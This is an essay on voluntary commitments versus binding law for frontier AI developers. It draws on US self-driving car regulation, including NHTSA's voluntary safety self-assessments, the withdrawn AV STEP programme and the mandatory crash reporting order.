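# Voluntary commitments and binding law for frontier AI developers, and the precedent of self-driving car reporting

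## What voluntary commitments and legal mandates are, and how to compare them

Voluntary commitments and legal mandates are the two main ways a government can get companies that build a new technology to adopt safety measures. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law requires it to make and that carries no penalty of its own if broken. A mandate is a duty imposed by a statute, regulation or official order, with a legal penalty for breach. Governments have tried both with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Seven AI companies made safety promises to the White House in July 2023, and the European Union and California have since passed laws that bind frontier developers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes whether obligations are mandatory or voluntary as a key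 difference among jurisdictions, and notes that much of global AI policy centres on voluntary ones.

The United States has already tried both voluntary commitments and legal mandates for self-driving cars. In 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, began inviting companies to publish assessments of their own safety. In 2021, it ordered them to report crashes.

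Governments usually have to choose between voluntary commitments and binding law when a technology has developed faster than the rules for it, and there is a respectable case for delaying a mandate. James Owens, then NHTSA's deputy head, made that case around the start of 2021 in *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology*. US law requires any vehicle safety standard to meet a clear safety need, be practicable and include a test that others can repeat. While engineers are still changing a design, there is no settled performance to test, and a regulator who writes a standard anyway may lock in the wrong design. Owens gave the example of airbags, which NHTSA mandated while it lacked important information about the early models. Those airbags killed or seriously injured many people, particularly women, who sat too close to the steering wheel.

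That is a good argument against early performance standards, but a much weaker one against a duty to disclose. To require companies to report every crash, a regulator has to define a crash, but it doesn't need to know how well the car ought to drive. So a regulator that cannot yet write a performance test can still require disclosure instead of only asking for it.

### Promises, duties and the forms between them

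Voluntary commitments are a form of self-regulation, which *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) defines as companies' voluntary adoption of guidelines, principles and oversight mechanisms "without direct legal mandates". *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems while they run, adds that participants set the standards themselves and that enforcement rests on reputation, contract and bilateral pressure. A customer can write a safety promise into a purchase agreement and sue if it is broken, but that right belongs to the customer and not to the public. The definition of a voluntary commitment includes the words "of its own" because a company that lies about keeping its promise may still break general laws against deceiving customers or investors. Those laws punish the lie, not the failure to run the promised safety test.

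Many arrangements are neither purely voluntary nor purely mandatory. For example, companies can choose whether to sign the European Commission's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, but those that don't sign are still bound by the transparency requirements in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) quotes a passage in which the Commission stresses that these requirements are law.

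Under another arrangement, the law requires a company to make its own rules but lets it decide their content. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, uses the term "meta-regulation" for deliberate efforts to induce private firms to create their own internal regulations. The idea is decades old and has had other names. *Management-Based Regulation* mentions "enforced self-regulation" and "mandated self-regulation", and finds examples in mine safety and on British railways. Coglianese and Mendelson, in *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation*, present meta-regulation as an alternative to command-and-control regulation, in which the government prescribes what firms must do. A law of this type can have a gap if it requires a company to write a safety plan but not to follow it.

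Some proposals mix voluntary and mandatory elements. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a programme in which companies could volunteer their self-driving vehicles for evaluation and might receive exemptions from federal design standards in return, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would have private bodies write the technical standards and audit developers, while a government body licensed and reviewed the private bodies. Any part of such a scheme is voluntary if a company that declines it loses only a benefit, whatever the scheme is called.

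All of these are duties or promises about a company's conduct, such as testing a product, disclosing how it works, or reporting what goes wrong. They apply whether or not anyone has been hurt. Liability, by contrast, starts with an injured person, who must bring a claim and show that the law makes the company answerable for the harm. Crash reporting is a duty about conduct even though the report follows a crash, because the company owes it regardless of fault and the regulator wants it in order to prevent further crashes. Meeting these duties does not make a company immune from liability. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, which contains the federal statutes on transport, a carmaker that complies with every safety standard can still be liable at common law, the judge-made law under which most injured people sue.

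### Four questions to ask of any promise or law

To compare a voluntary commitment with a law, we can ask whom each one covers, what exactly it requires of them, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. The last two answers determine whether the commitment or law is enforceable, meaning that someone can both detect a breach and impose a consequence for it.

Suppose an AI developer called Tarn announces that before it releases a powerful new model, it will test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that it will publish the results. A legislature then turns this commitment into a statute.

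| | Tarn's promise | The same promise as a law |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Tarn, for the models that Tarn considers powerful | Every developer that spends over $100 million on training a model |
| What do they owe? | A test of some kind, and results in whatever detail Tarn likes | A test by a method that the regulator publishes, and full results within 30 days |
| Who checks? | Anyone who reads Tarn's website | Inspectors with a right to see the records |
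| What follows a breach? | Criticism, perhaps some lost customers | A fine of up to $1 million a day |

The law's clearest advantage is that it covers rivals that would never have signed a commitment. But it applies only above a cost threshold, which the promise doesn't have. A developer that builds an equally dangerous model for $90 million has no duties under the law, while Tarn can choose to test its cheap models too. A mandate's coverage depends on the threshold, which legislators have to guess in advance.

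A promise is hard to break when it is vague about what the company must do. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the companies in the 2023 White House commitments did not explain how the results of red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, would affect the decision to release it. A company could find something alarming, release the model anyway, and still have kept its word. Statutes can be just as vague, but a regulator or a court eventually has to decide what they mean, whereas a company interprets its own voluntary commitments.

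Self-regulation has the most trouble with verification. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that self-reporting, with no external verification, is the only accountability mechanism behind frontier developers' voluntary commitments. *Beyond Training*, which takes an engineering perspective, rates governance measures under four political scenarios and finds three that are blocked under self-regulation but not under the other scenarios. All three require a company to attest to something about its systems, and an attestation means little unless a trusted outsider certifies it. However, *Beyond Training* defines its self-regulation scenario as having no independent certifier, so companies that hired one and gave it real access would be in a better position than this finding suggests.

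An overseer can also be good at detecting violations but unable to penalize them, or the reverse. An outside auditor whom Tarn invites into its offices may find more than a regulator with no technical staff, but if Tarn ignores the auditor, the only remaining consequence is publicity. The regulator could fine Tarn but would have no evidence to base a fine on. Tarn can also amend its promise before breaking it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes developers' commitments as open to this kind of unilateral revision. Companies can lobby to change a law, but they need a legislature to agree.

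### The law beneath US vehicle safety policy

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966 to address rising road deaths and injuries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2017). NHTSA administers the act and has issued dozens of standards on things like tyres, door latches and airbags. Owens puts US road deaths at 4.74 per 100 million miles driven in 1970 and 1.1 in 2019. He attributes the fall partly to safer vehicles and partly to changes in driving laws and social norms.

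Unlike regulators in many other countries, NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale. Under the U.S. Code, the manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet the standards and attaches a permanent label to each one. It may not issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate was false or misleading in a material respect. In November 1971, a maker of tow-truck bodies in Chattanooga wrote about the lack of any record that the department had approved its clearance lamps. NHTSA replied that it does not "approve" vehicles and that conformity was the manufacturer's responsibility.

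The standards to which manufacturers self-certify cover only a relatively small part of a vehicle, but the rest is still regulated. Under a general rule, no vehicle or piece of equipment may present an unreasonable risk to safety. Owens describes this rule as a common performance standard for everything on the road, including technology for which nobody has yet written a specific test.

NHTSA enforces that rule after sale, and it has strong investigative powers. It gets its authority through the Secretary of Transportation, whom the U.S. Code empowers to enter factories, copy records, summon witnesses and impound a crashed vehicle for up to 72 hours. The Secretary may also require any person, "by general or special order", to file reports or answer questions under oath. NHTSA used that last power for its crash reporting order in 2021. A court can punish continued refusal to comply as contempt.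 As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* sets the maximum penalty for withholding a required report at $27,874 per violation per day, up to $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. A company that knowingly gives false information in a defect investigation, after certifying it as accurate, risks a civil penalty of at most $1,364,624 for a related series, about a hundredth as much.

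NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation uses information the agency receives to look for safety defects in vehicles already in use. NHTSA has put the office's staff at more than 90 people, and an inquiry usually takes 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the agency makes an initial decision that a defect exists, it must notify the manufacturer, publish the decision and hear the manufacturer's side. If its final decision is the same, the U.S. Code requires it to order the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy the defect at no charge.

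Most recalls happen without a formal order. NHTSA counts more than 390 million vehicles recalled since 1966, and manufacturers started many of those recalls themselves. People call these recalls voluntary, which is misleading because a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must by law notify the government and the owners.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a human driver must supervise at all times, even when the car steers and brakes itself. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. A Level 3 system drives under set conditions, and a person must take over when those conditions end. A Level 4 system needs no person within its set conditions. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere, but nobody sells one yet.

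There is still no federal standard for how well automated driving systems drive. By March 2026, NHTSA had finalised one rule on automated vehicles, which covers occupant protection in a crash. The new rulemakings it reported to Congress that month would adapt the standards for lights, wipers and gear selection to cars without manual controls (NHTSA, 2026). The general rule against unreasonable risk has applied throughout, as have NHTSA's powers to enforce it. In August 2024, for example, General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles to close a federal investigation.

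Voluntary reporting for self-driving cars always supplemented binding law. In 2017, NHTSA invited companies to publish safety self-assessments. It did not penalize those that declined, and it did not endorse or approve the reports that others published. But all of these companies, whether or not they published, had to answer the agency's questions, disclose the safety defects they found and recall their vehicles if ordered to. When seven AI companies made their promises to the White House in 2023, no federal agency had a comparable general power to order an unsafe AI model off the market.

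## The voluntary safety reports of self-driving car companies

On 12 September 2017, NHTSA invited every company testing or deploying an automated driving system to publish a report on how it dealt with safety. The invitation was part of *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, NHTSA's guidance for systems at Levels 3 to 5. This guidance replaced a policy that the Obama administration had issued a year earlier, which also asked companies for a safety assessment. Laing (2018) reported in the *Detroit News* article *Few Carmakers Submit Self-Driving Car Safety Reports* that Anthony Foxx, Obama's transport secretary, said making those assessments compulsory had been under consideration.

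The Trump administration kept the reports voluntary and shortened their list of subjects. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, in *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, welcomed the removal of privacy, registration and ethics from the list. The think tank argued that privacy belonged to the Federal Trade Commission and registration to the states, and that nobody agreed on the right ethical framework for a self-driving car.

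### What NHTSA asked companies to describe

The guidance sets out 12 "safety elements". The table below lists them with the hours NHTSA expects a company to spend writing up each one. US agencies need approval from the White House budget office before they collect information from the public, even when responding is voluntary, and they have to estimate the work involved. The hours come from NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice about renewing that approval.

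| Safety element | What a company describes | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | How its design process finds hazards and plans for malfunctions | 30 |
| Operational design domain | The roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system can handle | 25 |
| Object and event detection and response | How the car reacts to other road users, roadworks and emergency vehicles | 45 |
| Fallback | How the car reaches a safe state when something fails | 90 |
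| Validation methods | Tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads | 90 |
| Human-machine interface | How the car tells people its status or asks them to take over | 25 |
| Cybersecurity | Defences against attacks on the vehicle's software | 25 |
| Crashworthiness | Protection for occupants and other road users in a crash | 25 |
| Post-crash behaviour | How the car makes itself safe after a crash, for example by cutting power | 25 |
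| Data recording | The data it keeps so that investigators can reconstruct a crash | 90 |
| Consumer education and training | How staff, dealers and customers learn what the system can't do | 45 |
| Federal, state and local laws | How the system follows traffic law, and copes when it has to cross a double line | 85 |

For each element, NHTSA suggested that a company state either that it had considered the element during development or that the element did not apply. The agency also hoped for a concise rather than exhaustive explanation. It told companies to leave out confidential business information because the reports would be public. It also said that no single standard existed for judging how well a company had handled an element, so each company could devise its own method. Companies could also choose the layout, length and wording of their reports.

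The agency wrote a sample for companies to follow, NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template*. It covers only crashworthiness, for an imaginary Level 4 car with four seats and two large doors. It consists of headings and prompts for information, such as summaries of crash simulations and physical tests and of how the car would protect pedestrians. The agency did not specifically ask in any prompt whether the car passed. Crashworthiness was also an odd example, because it accounts for only 25 of the 600 hours and is the subject on which a self-driving car differs least from an ordinary one. Companies had no sample for validation or fallback, which account for 90 hours each.

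A company published its report on its own website and chose when to do so. NHTSA encouraged companies to publish before they put cars on public roads, but it did not ask them to delay testing if they hadn't. The agency then linked to the report from its online *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index, with a notice that inclusion did not mean federal endorsement or approval. It also urged the states not to write the guidance into their own laws, because it wanted to be the only regulator of the design and performance of self-driving systems.

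### What the first reports disclosed

A year after the invitation, three companies had published reports. General Motors' report was 33 pages long, Ford's was 44, and the one from Waymo, Google's sister company, was 43.

General Motors reported that each of its test cars had two people in the front seats and kept the normal driving controls. Ford reported using a safety driver and a "co-pilot", both trained and certified beforehand. These disclosures are useful because they are specific enough to be proved false. For example, anyone who saw a Ford test car with only one person in it would know that Ford had departed from its report.

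Other statements were much harder to test. Waymo wrote that it "conducts extensive testing" on public roads, on a closed course and in simulation, but nobody could contradict that without knowing how much testing counts as extensive. General Motors promised to keep its human testers until the cars were capable of safe driverless operation, which left the company to decide when that was and on what evidence. Waymo did say plainly that it had designed its system to work with no human driver. That mattered a good deal to other road users, because there would be nobody on board to correct a mistake.

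John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group in Los Angeles, told Laing that the three reports were more like "slick marketing brochures" than evidence of which tests the cars had passed. He blamed the lack of real standards for what a report should contain. This is a fair reading of the guidance, because a company could follow it and describe its testing at length without giving any results.

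NHTSA's deputy head, Heidi King, defended the voluntary approach in a speech that summer. She said it suited a technology that was still developing, "because a need to regulate hasn't been demonstrated". But the reports could hardly have demonstrated such a need, because a company whose cars kept failing at junctions had no reason to write about it, and NHTSA had not asked for failure rates.

The administration also said that it lacked the power to make companies publish safety assessments, though its critics disagreed. NHTSA could already order companies to report to it, as it later did for crashes, so the disagreement was only about whether it could make them publish. Even without that power, a regulator can often release much of the information it collects.

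### How many companies took part

Simpson counted 55 companies with permission to test self-driving cars in California in September 2018. If the scheme were working, he said, there would be 55 reports. Laing asked several of the carmakers without a report whether they planned to publish one. Honda had no plan to publish soon, and Hyundai said it would not release anything at that point. Toyota said it would "continue to explore" the idea. Volkswagen said it would submit a report when it began testing and deploying cars in the United States.

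The number of companies publishing reports grew slowly. Some time after late 2018, NHTSA congratulated 12 organisations, including Apple, Uber, Bosch and Mercedes-Benz, in *U.S. Department of Transportation Recognizes Companies for Publicly Releasing AV Safety Self-Assessments*. In its February 2025 notice, NHTSA counted 27 companies that had published since the scheme began just over seven years earlier, or 46% of the 59 that it thought might have done so.

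The 59 came from three lists that NHTSA merged in October 2024: its own index, the holders of self-driving permits in California, and the companies that had filed reports under the crash reporting order. Staff then removed companies that no longer operated in the United States. This method probably overstates the share of companies that published safety reports. It included every company on the index, but included companies that had not published only if they held a Californian permit or had reported a crash. It would miss a company that tested only in Texas and had neither published a safety report nor reported a crash. The count also gives a start-up with two test cars the same weight as Waymo, so it is a poor guide to how much self-driving traffic the reports covered.

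According to NHTSA's breakdown, two of the 27 companies had only a web page with no structured report, and four had links that no longer worked. That leaves 21 companies, or 36% of the 59, with a dated report that the public could open.

In 2017 NHTSA presumed that companies would wish to update their reports over time. The industry rewrites its software constantly, but in 2025 NHTSA was not aware that any of the 27 companies had updated its full report, although two had added an appendix. Its records of updates may be incomplete. General Motors, Ford and Waymo had all published reports by September 2018, yet the breakdown dates only one report to 2018 and none to 2017. Unless those dates are wrong, at least two of the three reports must have been taken offline, reduced to a web page or replaced by a later version.

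NHTSA had expected far more reports than it received. Its 2025 notice estimates that the whole industry spends 2,400 hours a year on them, down 9,600 from the previous estimate of 12,000. NHTSA assumes 600 hours per report, so the previous estimate works out to 20 reports a year, but companies had published about four a year. NHTSA puts the cost of each report at $70,596, based on the pay of an engineering manager in the car industry. That cost alone is unlikely to have deterred Toyota or Honda, neither of which has a report on the index.

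By August 2026 NHTSA listed 26 companies, including Volkswagen. Tesla, BMW and Nissan were absent, though all three had held California testing permits in 2018. NHTSA had removed nine others, including Uber, Lyft and Argo AI, because their links had stopped working. At least one of the nine, Robomart, was still active, and that summer NHTSA was reviewing its application to run driverless vehicles that don't meet every federal standard. Bosch, which NHTSA had congratulated for publishing, was in neither group.

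These gaps exist because the index only links to reports on companies' own websites. When a company takes its report down, the report disappears from the public record unless someone else has saved a copy. The index therefore no longer helps anyone compare Uber's account of its safety practices with what its cars did.

### The argument over making the reports compulsory

NHTSA has a reasonable case for the scheme. State officials told the agency that they would use the reports to judge the safety of self-driving cars on their roads, and some states may consider a report when deciding on a permit. NHTSA says states have also used the reports to brief police and emergency crews. Companies could use the reports to explain themselves to the public without revealing trade secrets. The public could look up what conditions a Level 4 car could handle, which they had nowhere to do before.

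Guidance is also quicker to issue and easier to change than formal rules, but this is an advantage only if the agency uses it. NHTSA replaced the 2016 policy within a year and encouraged companies to start using the new version on the day it came out. It said in 2017 that it planned to update the guidance regularly as it learned more. It then left the 12 elements unchanged for the next nine years and started its first update of the technical guidance only in the summer of 2026, as it acknowledged in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

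In October 2024, NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the scheme and received three replies, one of which was about vehicle lighting. The other two came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Both supported continuing to collect the reports but thought the scheme fell short.

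The institute criticized NHTSA for not asking companies to say how they would share the information needed for independent evaluations, which "could validate or contradict safety claims". It wanted each company to describe how and where it would publish data on its crashes and on how much its cars had driven, separately from anything that California or NHTSA required it to report. The change would have been modest, since the reports themselves would have stayed voluntary.

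The NTSB wanted to go further. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote that "simply extending the collection period is insufficient" and reminded NHTSA of two open recommendations, to require companies to submit the reports (H-19-47) and to set up a process for evaluating them on an ongoing basis (H-19-48). The second recommendation matters as much as the first, because if NHTSA had made the reports compulsory without reading them critically, it would have collected 59 instead of 27, but they would have been just as promotional.

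NHTSA told both critics that it was only renewing its permission to collect information under the 2017 guidance, and that revising the guidance was outside the scope of the renewal. It said it would keep discussing the recommendations with the NTSB and was still researching ways to evaluate self-driving cars objectively. The answer is procedurally correct, but NHTSA wrote the guidance and could have opened a revision at any time, so it does not explain why the agency preferred to leave the reports as they were. The index now shows approval until April 2028.

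In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about a trend of self-driving cars sometimes failing to yield to emergency crews and getting in their way, according to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable. The 2017 guidance had already told companies that their systems should cope with emergency vehicles and with police directing traffic by hand. But NHTSA had no process for comparing what companies wrote with how their cars behaved, so a company could have written a good page on the subject and still had cars that blocked fire engines. Morrison's letter was also a request, urging developers to give the problem priority. NHTSA planned to meet them by the end of the month.

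### Sharing data voluntarily

In June 2020 NHTSA also launched the AV TEST Initiative, a public website where companies and states could share the locations of self-driving tests. Nine companies and eight states joined at the start, and the programme later grew to 19 states and 38 other participants, according to FreightWaves' *NHTSA rejects call to make AV test reporting mandatory*. The initiative asked for less than a self-assessment did, essentially high-level information about tests and state and local rules.

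The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truck drivers, asked NHTSA to make participation compulsory and to add safety data. NHTSA refused, saying both requests were outside the project's scope. Its stated aim was a database of testing activity, and it did not want to include information that it would use to judge whether the systems were safe. A spokesman for the truckers called this confusing, since NHTSA had already ordered companies to report crashes. The agency's first press release had also promised "other safety-related information". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body, complained that NHTSA was making too little use of the information it collected.

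Until the crash reporting order, NHTSA had no regular source of crash data for automated vehicles. It learned of crashes from news stories, the police, or companies that chose to notify it, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

Crash counts are also hard to interpret without mileage, which is why the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked for both. If one company reports 40 crashes over 20 million miles and another reports 10 over 1 million, the first has four times as many crashes but one-fifth the crash rate. Waymo now voluntarily publishes its mileage and a comparison of its injury crashes with those of human drivers. These figures are far more informative than a description of a testing programme, because they cover what happened on the road and critics can recalculate them.

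Waymo chooses which human drivers to compare its cars with, and the result depends on that choice, because human crash rates vary between cities and types of road, and police records miss many minor collisions. Outsiders can check part of the comparison against the crash reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, so this voluntary disclosure is credible partly because other reporting is mandatory. A company with a worse record than Waymo's has a strong reason not to publish the same figures.

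### AV STEP, a voluntary scheme with an incentive

NHTSA's most ambitious voluntary scheme, AV STEP, never began. The agency proposed it in the last week of the Biden administration, in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025). Companies that joined would have accepted outside scrutiny, and some would have received valuable benefits in return.

That inducement was an exemption from federal design standards, many of which were written for cars with human drivers. The brake standard, for instance, requires a foot-operated pedal, so a company building a car with no pedals needs NHTSA's permission. AV STEP would have offered such companies a route to an exemption designed for self-driving vehicles. But a company that installs its system in an ordinary car, with pedals and a steering wheel, can generally put that car on the road without asking NHTSA. It could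 also have joined AV STEP, but the main benefit would have been showing the public that it took safety seriously.

A company would first have applied with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system was acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Regulators already rely on safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. An independent body with relevant expertise would have assessed the safety case and the company's procedures. NHTSA would then have reviewed the application, asked for more information if necessary and set terms for taking part. Once admitted, the company would have reported regularly and after certain events, and NHTSA planned to publish much of what it received.

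The proposal had two levels, Step 1 for vehicles with trained staff who watched the system and could step in, and Step 2 for vehicles without them. The requirements differed because a person ready to intervene can make up for a software fault.

AV STEP would have fixed most of what critics disliked about the self-assessments. An outside expert would have read the evidence, NHTSA would have read the expert's findings, and the company would have had to keep reporting. Admission to the programme would have meant that a company had followed well-documented engineering processes and had the resources to manage risks. NHTSA did not present it as an assurance that the cars were safe, because no existing test could establish that. The agency hoped the programme would produce the data it needed to write performance standards later.

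NHTSA withdrew the proposal in late June 2026. In its official summary, it cited its own re-evaluation, the comments it had received and progress on other initiatives. According to the withdrawal notice, quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA had wanted to oversee "a substantial volume of ADS operations", but the industry's comments suggested that participation would be "minimal". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had warned that most companies would probably decide that the programme's benefits did not justify the reporting. The ACES Mobility Coalition, another industry group, saw no meaningful safety benefit in the programme.

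Safety advocates were dissatisfied for the opposite reason. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, wanted the programme to be mandatory because it thought companies should not be able to run unproven technology on unpredictable public roads. A voluntary programme would have left out any company that chose not to join, however many cars it had. Other commenters doubted that the independent assessors would work as NHTSA intended, and commenters disagreed about how the programme would fit with state rules. NHTSA concluded that few companies would take part.

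The low turnout was a forecast, based largely on comments from companies that had an interest in lighter terms. NHTSA had also weakened the incentive to join by then. In April 2025, three months after proposing AV STEP, it opened an existing exemption programme for research and demonstrations to vehicles built in the United States. In June 2025 it announced a faster process for exemptions that allow commercial use. A company that could get an exemption by another route had less reason to accept AV STEP's independent assessment. Venable reports that NHTSA gave the newer initiatives as a reason for the withdrawal, because it thought they served its aims better. The withdrawal therefore shows only that companies were unlikely to accept outside scrutiny for a benefit they could get elsewhere, not that they will always refuse it.

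The remaining exemption routes do carry binding conditions. Under the new process, NHTSA issues an "operational authorization" with each commercial exemption, setting out what the company may do at first. It can then change the terms as the technology develops or safety problems appear. In the summer of 2026 it gave Zoox, which builds robotaxis without manual controls, a temporary exemption to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Companies can choose whether to apply, but they must follow the terms of any exemption they receive. These conditions don't cover ordinary cars fitted with self-driving systems, which need no exemption and would have been eligible for AV STEP.

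NHTSA is replacing the 2017 guidance. It intends to release drafts one chapter at a time and combine them into a single document after public comment, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. The subjects include dealing with emergency crews and using remote staff to assist driverless cars. Comments on the guidance are open for a year and NHTSA may extend that, so companies are unlikely to see a final version before the second half of 2027. In September 2026 the Department of Transportation also published a national strategy that supersedes its earlier policy statements on automated vehicles. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the strategy creates no new binding obligations.

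## Compulsory crash reporting for self-driving cars

On 29 June 2021, NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance, according to *Hands Off No More* (2021), a briefing by the law firm Jones Day. The safety self-assessments stayed voluntary, but a listed company that failed to report its crashes risked a daily fine.

The opening pages of NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) explain why the agency needed prompt reports of crashes to find defects early. A self-driving car relies on software to recognise other road users and decide how to respond to them, and the company can change that software remotely after the car is on the road. Drivers might also rely too much on Level 2 systems, which the public could already buy. US courts had accepted in the 1970s that foreseeable misuse can support a finding that a vehicle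 is defective, and that the safety law is meant to prevent serious injuries before they happen.

NHTSA hadn't been getting this crash information, and companies had little reason to volunteer it, since a company that reported every crash would have looked worse than a rival that didn't. Steven Cliff, then NHTSA's acting head, also hoped that compulsory reports would "help instill public confidence" in federal oversight, according to Land Line's *NHTSA mandates crash reports from automated vehicle companies* (2021).

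### How the order works

NHTSA used its existing power to demand reports, so it did not need a new law or regulation. A new vehicle standard would have taken years. Each company's duty began when NHTSA served the order on it, and covered any relevant crash that the company learned of ten or more days after that. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also had to approve the collection of reports, and it gave emergency approval for six months the day after NHTSA asked (NHTSA, 2021).

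NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the version now in force. By May 2026 it named 106 companies, including carmakers, software suppliers, chip companies and robotaxi operators. Honda, BMW and Nissan are on the list, though none has a safety self-assessment on NHTSA's index. The copy for Nuro, a developer of self-driving vehicles, is addressed to James Owens, the former NHTSA deputy head who had argued against writing performance standards too early.

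A company does not have to report crashes until NHTSA serves it with the order, however many cars it runs. NHTSA therefore has to notice new developers and add them, and it expects to add about four a year. Coverage is weaker than under a statute that applies to everyone who meets a definition, but every company knows whether it has to report.

A company must report a crash if its system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash through the end of the crash. Without that margin, a company could leave out a crash in which the system switched off two seconds before impact. Since 2025 the order has also covered crashes in which someone tried and failed to switch the system on during those 30 seconds, because a driver may wrongly believe that the car has taken over.

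The definition of a crash is broad too. It includes any physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An operator must report a crash even if its own car touches nothing, for example when its robotaxi brakes sharply and two other cars collide as a result.

The deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of the crash, which may be days or weeks later. Notice means information from any source and in any form, including a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified it. NHTSA wants the first report while the evidence is fresh, and accepts that some details will be missing or wrong.

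How quickly a company has to report depends on the type of system and the severity of the crash:

| What happened | Level 2 system | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, or an airbag deployed | Within five days | Within five days |
| None of those, but a vehicle needed towing | No report | Within five days |
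| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the car hit something or was the only vehicle in the crash | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

If a company files a five-day report and later learns material new information, such as a change in the severity of an injury, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month.

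NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets and plans to update them monthly. It removes personal information, including the exact date of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. A company can request confidentiality for only three fields: the name of the automation version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. It has to mark the exact words in the narrative it wants to hide and send NHTSA a supporting request. Those words stay out of public view while NHTSA's chief counsel decides. NHTSA refused from the start to promise confidentiality for anything else, reasoning that police reports and public crash databases already contain that kind of information.

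### What the 2025 amendment cut

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, moved companies to a new web form without changing what they had to report (NHTSA, *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, 2021). The amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 changed much more.

NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting a serious crash from one day to five. Previously, a carmaker, its software supplier and a robotaxi operator might each have had to report the same crash. Now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. NHTSA also stopped requiring updates at fixed intervals when there was nothing new to add, and it removed some fields from the form.

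These changes lose little, but two others have drawbacks. Under the earlier versions, a company had to file every month even if it had no crashes to report. By filing an empty report, the company stated that it knew of no reportable crashes, and it could be exposed if this was false. Now, when a company files nothing, NHTSA has to find out whether it had no crashes to report or ignored the order.

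The other change that weakened the reporting rule was the $1,000 damage threshold. Companies no longer have to report minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the self-driving car, many of which happen while the self-driving car is stationary. NHTSA says that, in its experience, these "fender bender" reports are rarely useful. But a car that brakes hard for no good reason also tends to get hit from behind, and unexpected braking was the fault that led to Cruise's August 2024 recall. A pattern of minor rear-end collisions could be the first sign of that fault.

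NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319 under the previous approval. NHTSA expects 9,574 filings a year and allows two hours for each, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time. At about $126 an hour, the reports cost the whole industry about $2.4 million a year. NHTSA estimates that a single self-assessment takes 600 hours. The compulsory reports take little time because companies describe one event in fixed fields, and they provide far more information about how the cars drive than self-assessments do.

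### What a late or false report can cost

The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, so a report that is 30 days late could cost a company $836,220. Penalties for a related series of violations are capped at $139,356,994, which a company would reach at that rate by filing 100 reports 50 days late each. NHTSA can also ask the Department of Justice to sue a company that won't answer.

The maximum penalty for one report that is three months late could be more than NHTSA estimates the whole industry spends on reporting in a year. The order also covers false and incomplete reports, so a company can't comply by filing a report that leaves out the worst part of the crash. However, NHTSA decides whether to pursue a penalty and how much to accept in a settlement.

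### Avride: from crash reports to a recall

Avride is a robotaxi start-up that works with Uber. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into its automated driving system after identifying 16 crashes, many in Dallas and some in Austin, according to The Machine Record, an online incident register. All the cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Some changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path. Others failed to stop for slow or stationary vehicles, or hit objects that partly blocked the lane.

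The law firm Covington (2026) explains that NHTSA opened the case after reviewing video of several incidents and the reports that Avride had filed under the order. The reports let NHTSA treat 16 separate events as a pattern, which would have been difficult with a few news stories and clips. The agency told reporters that the cars' behaviour might show "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

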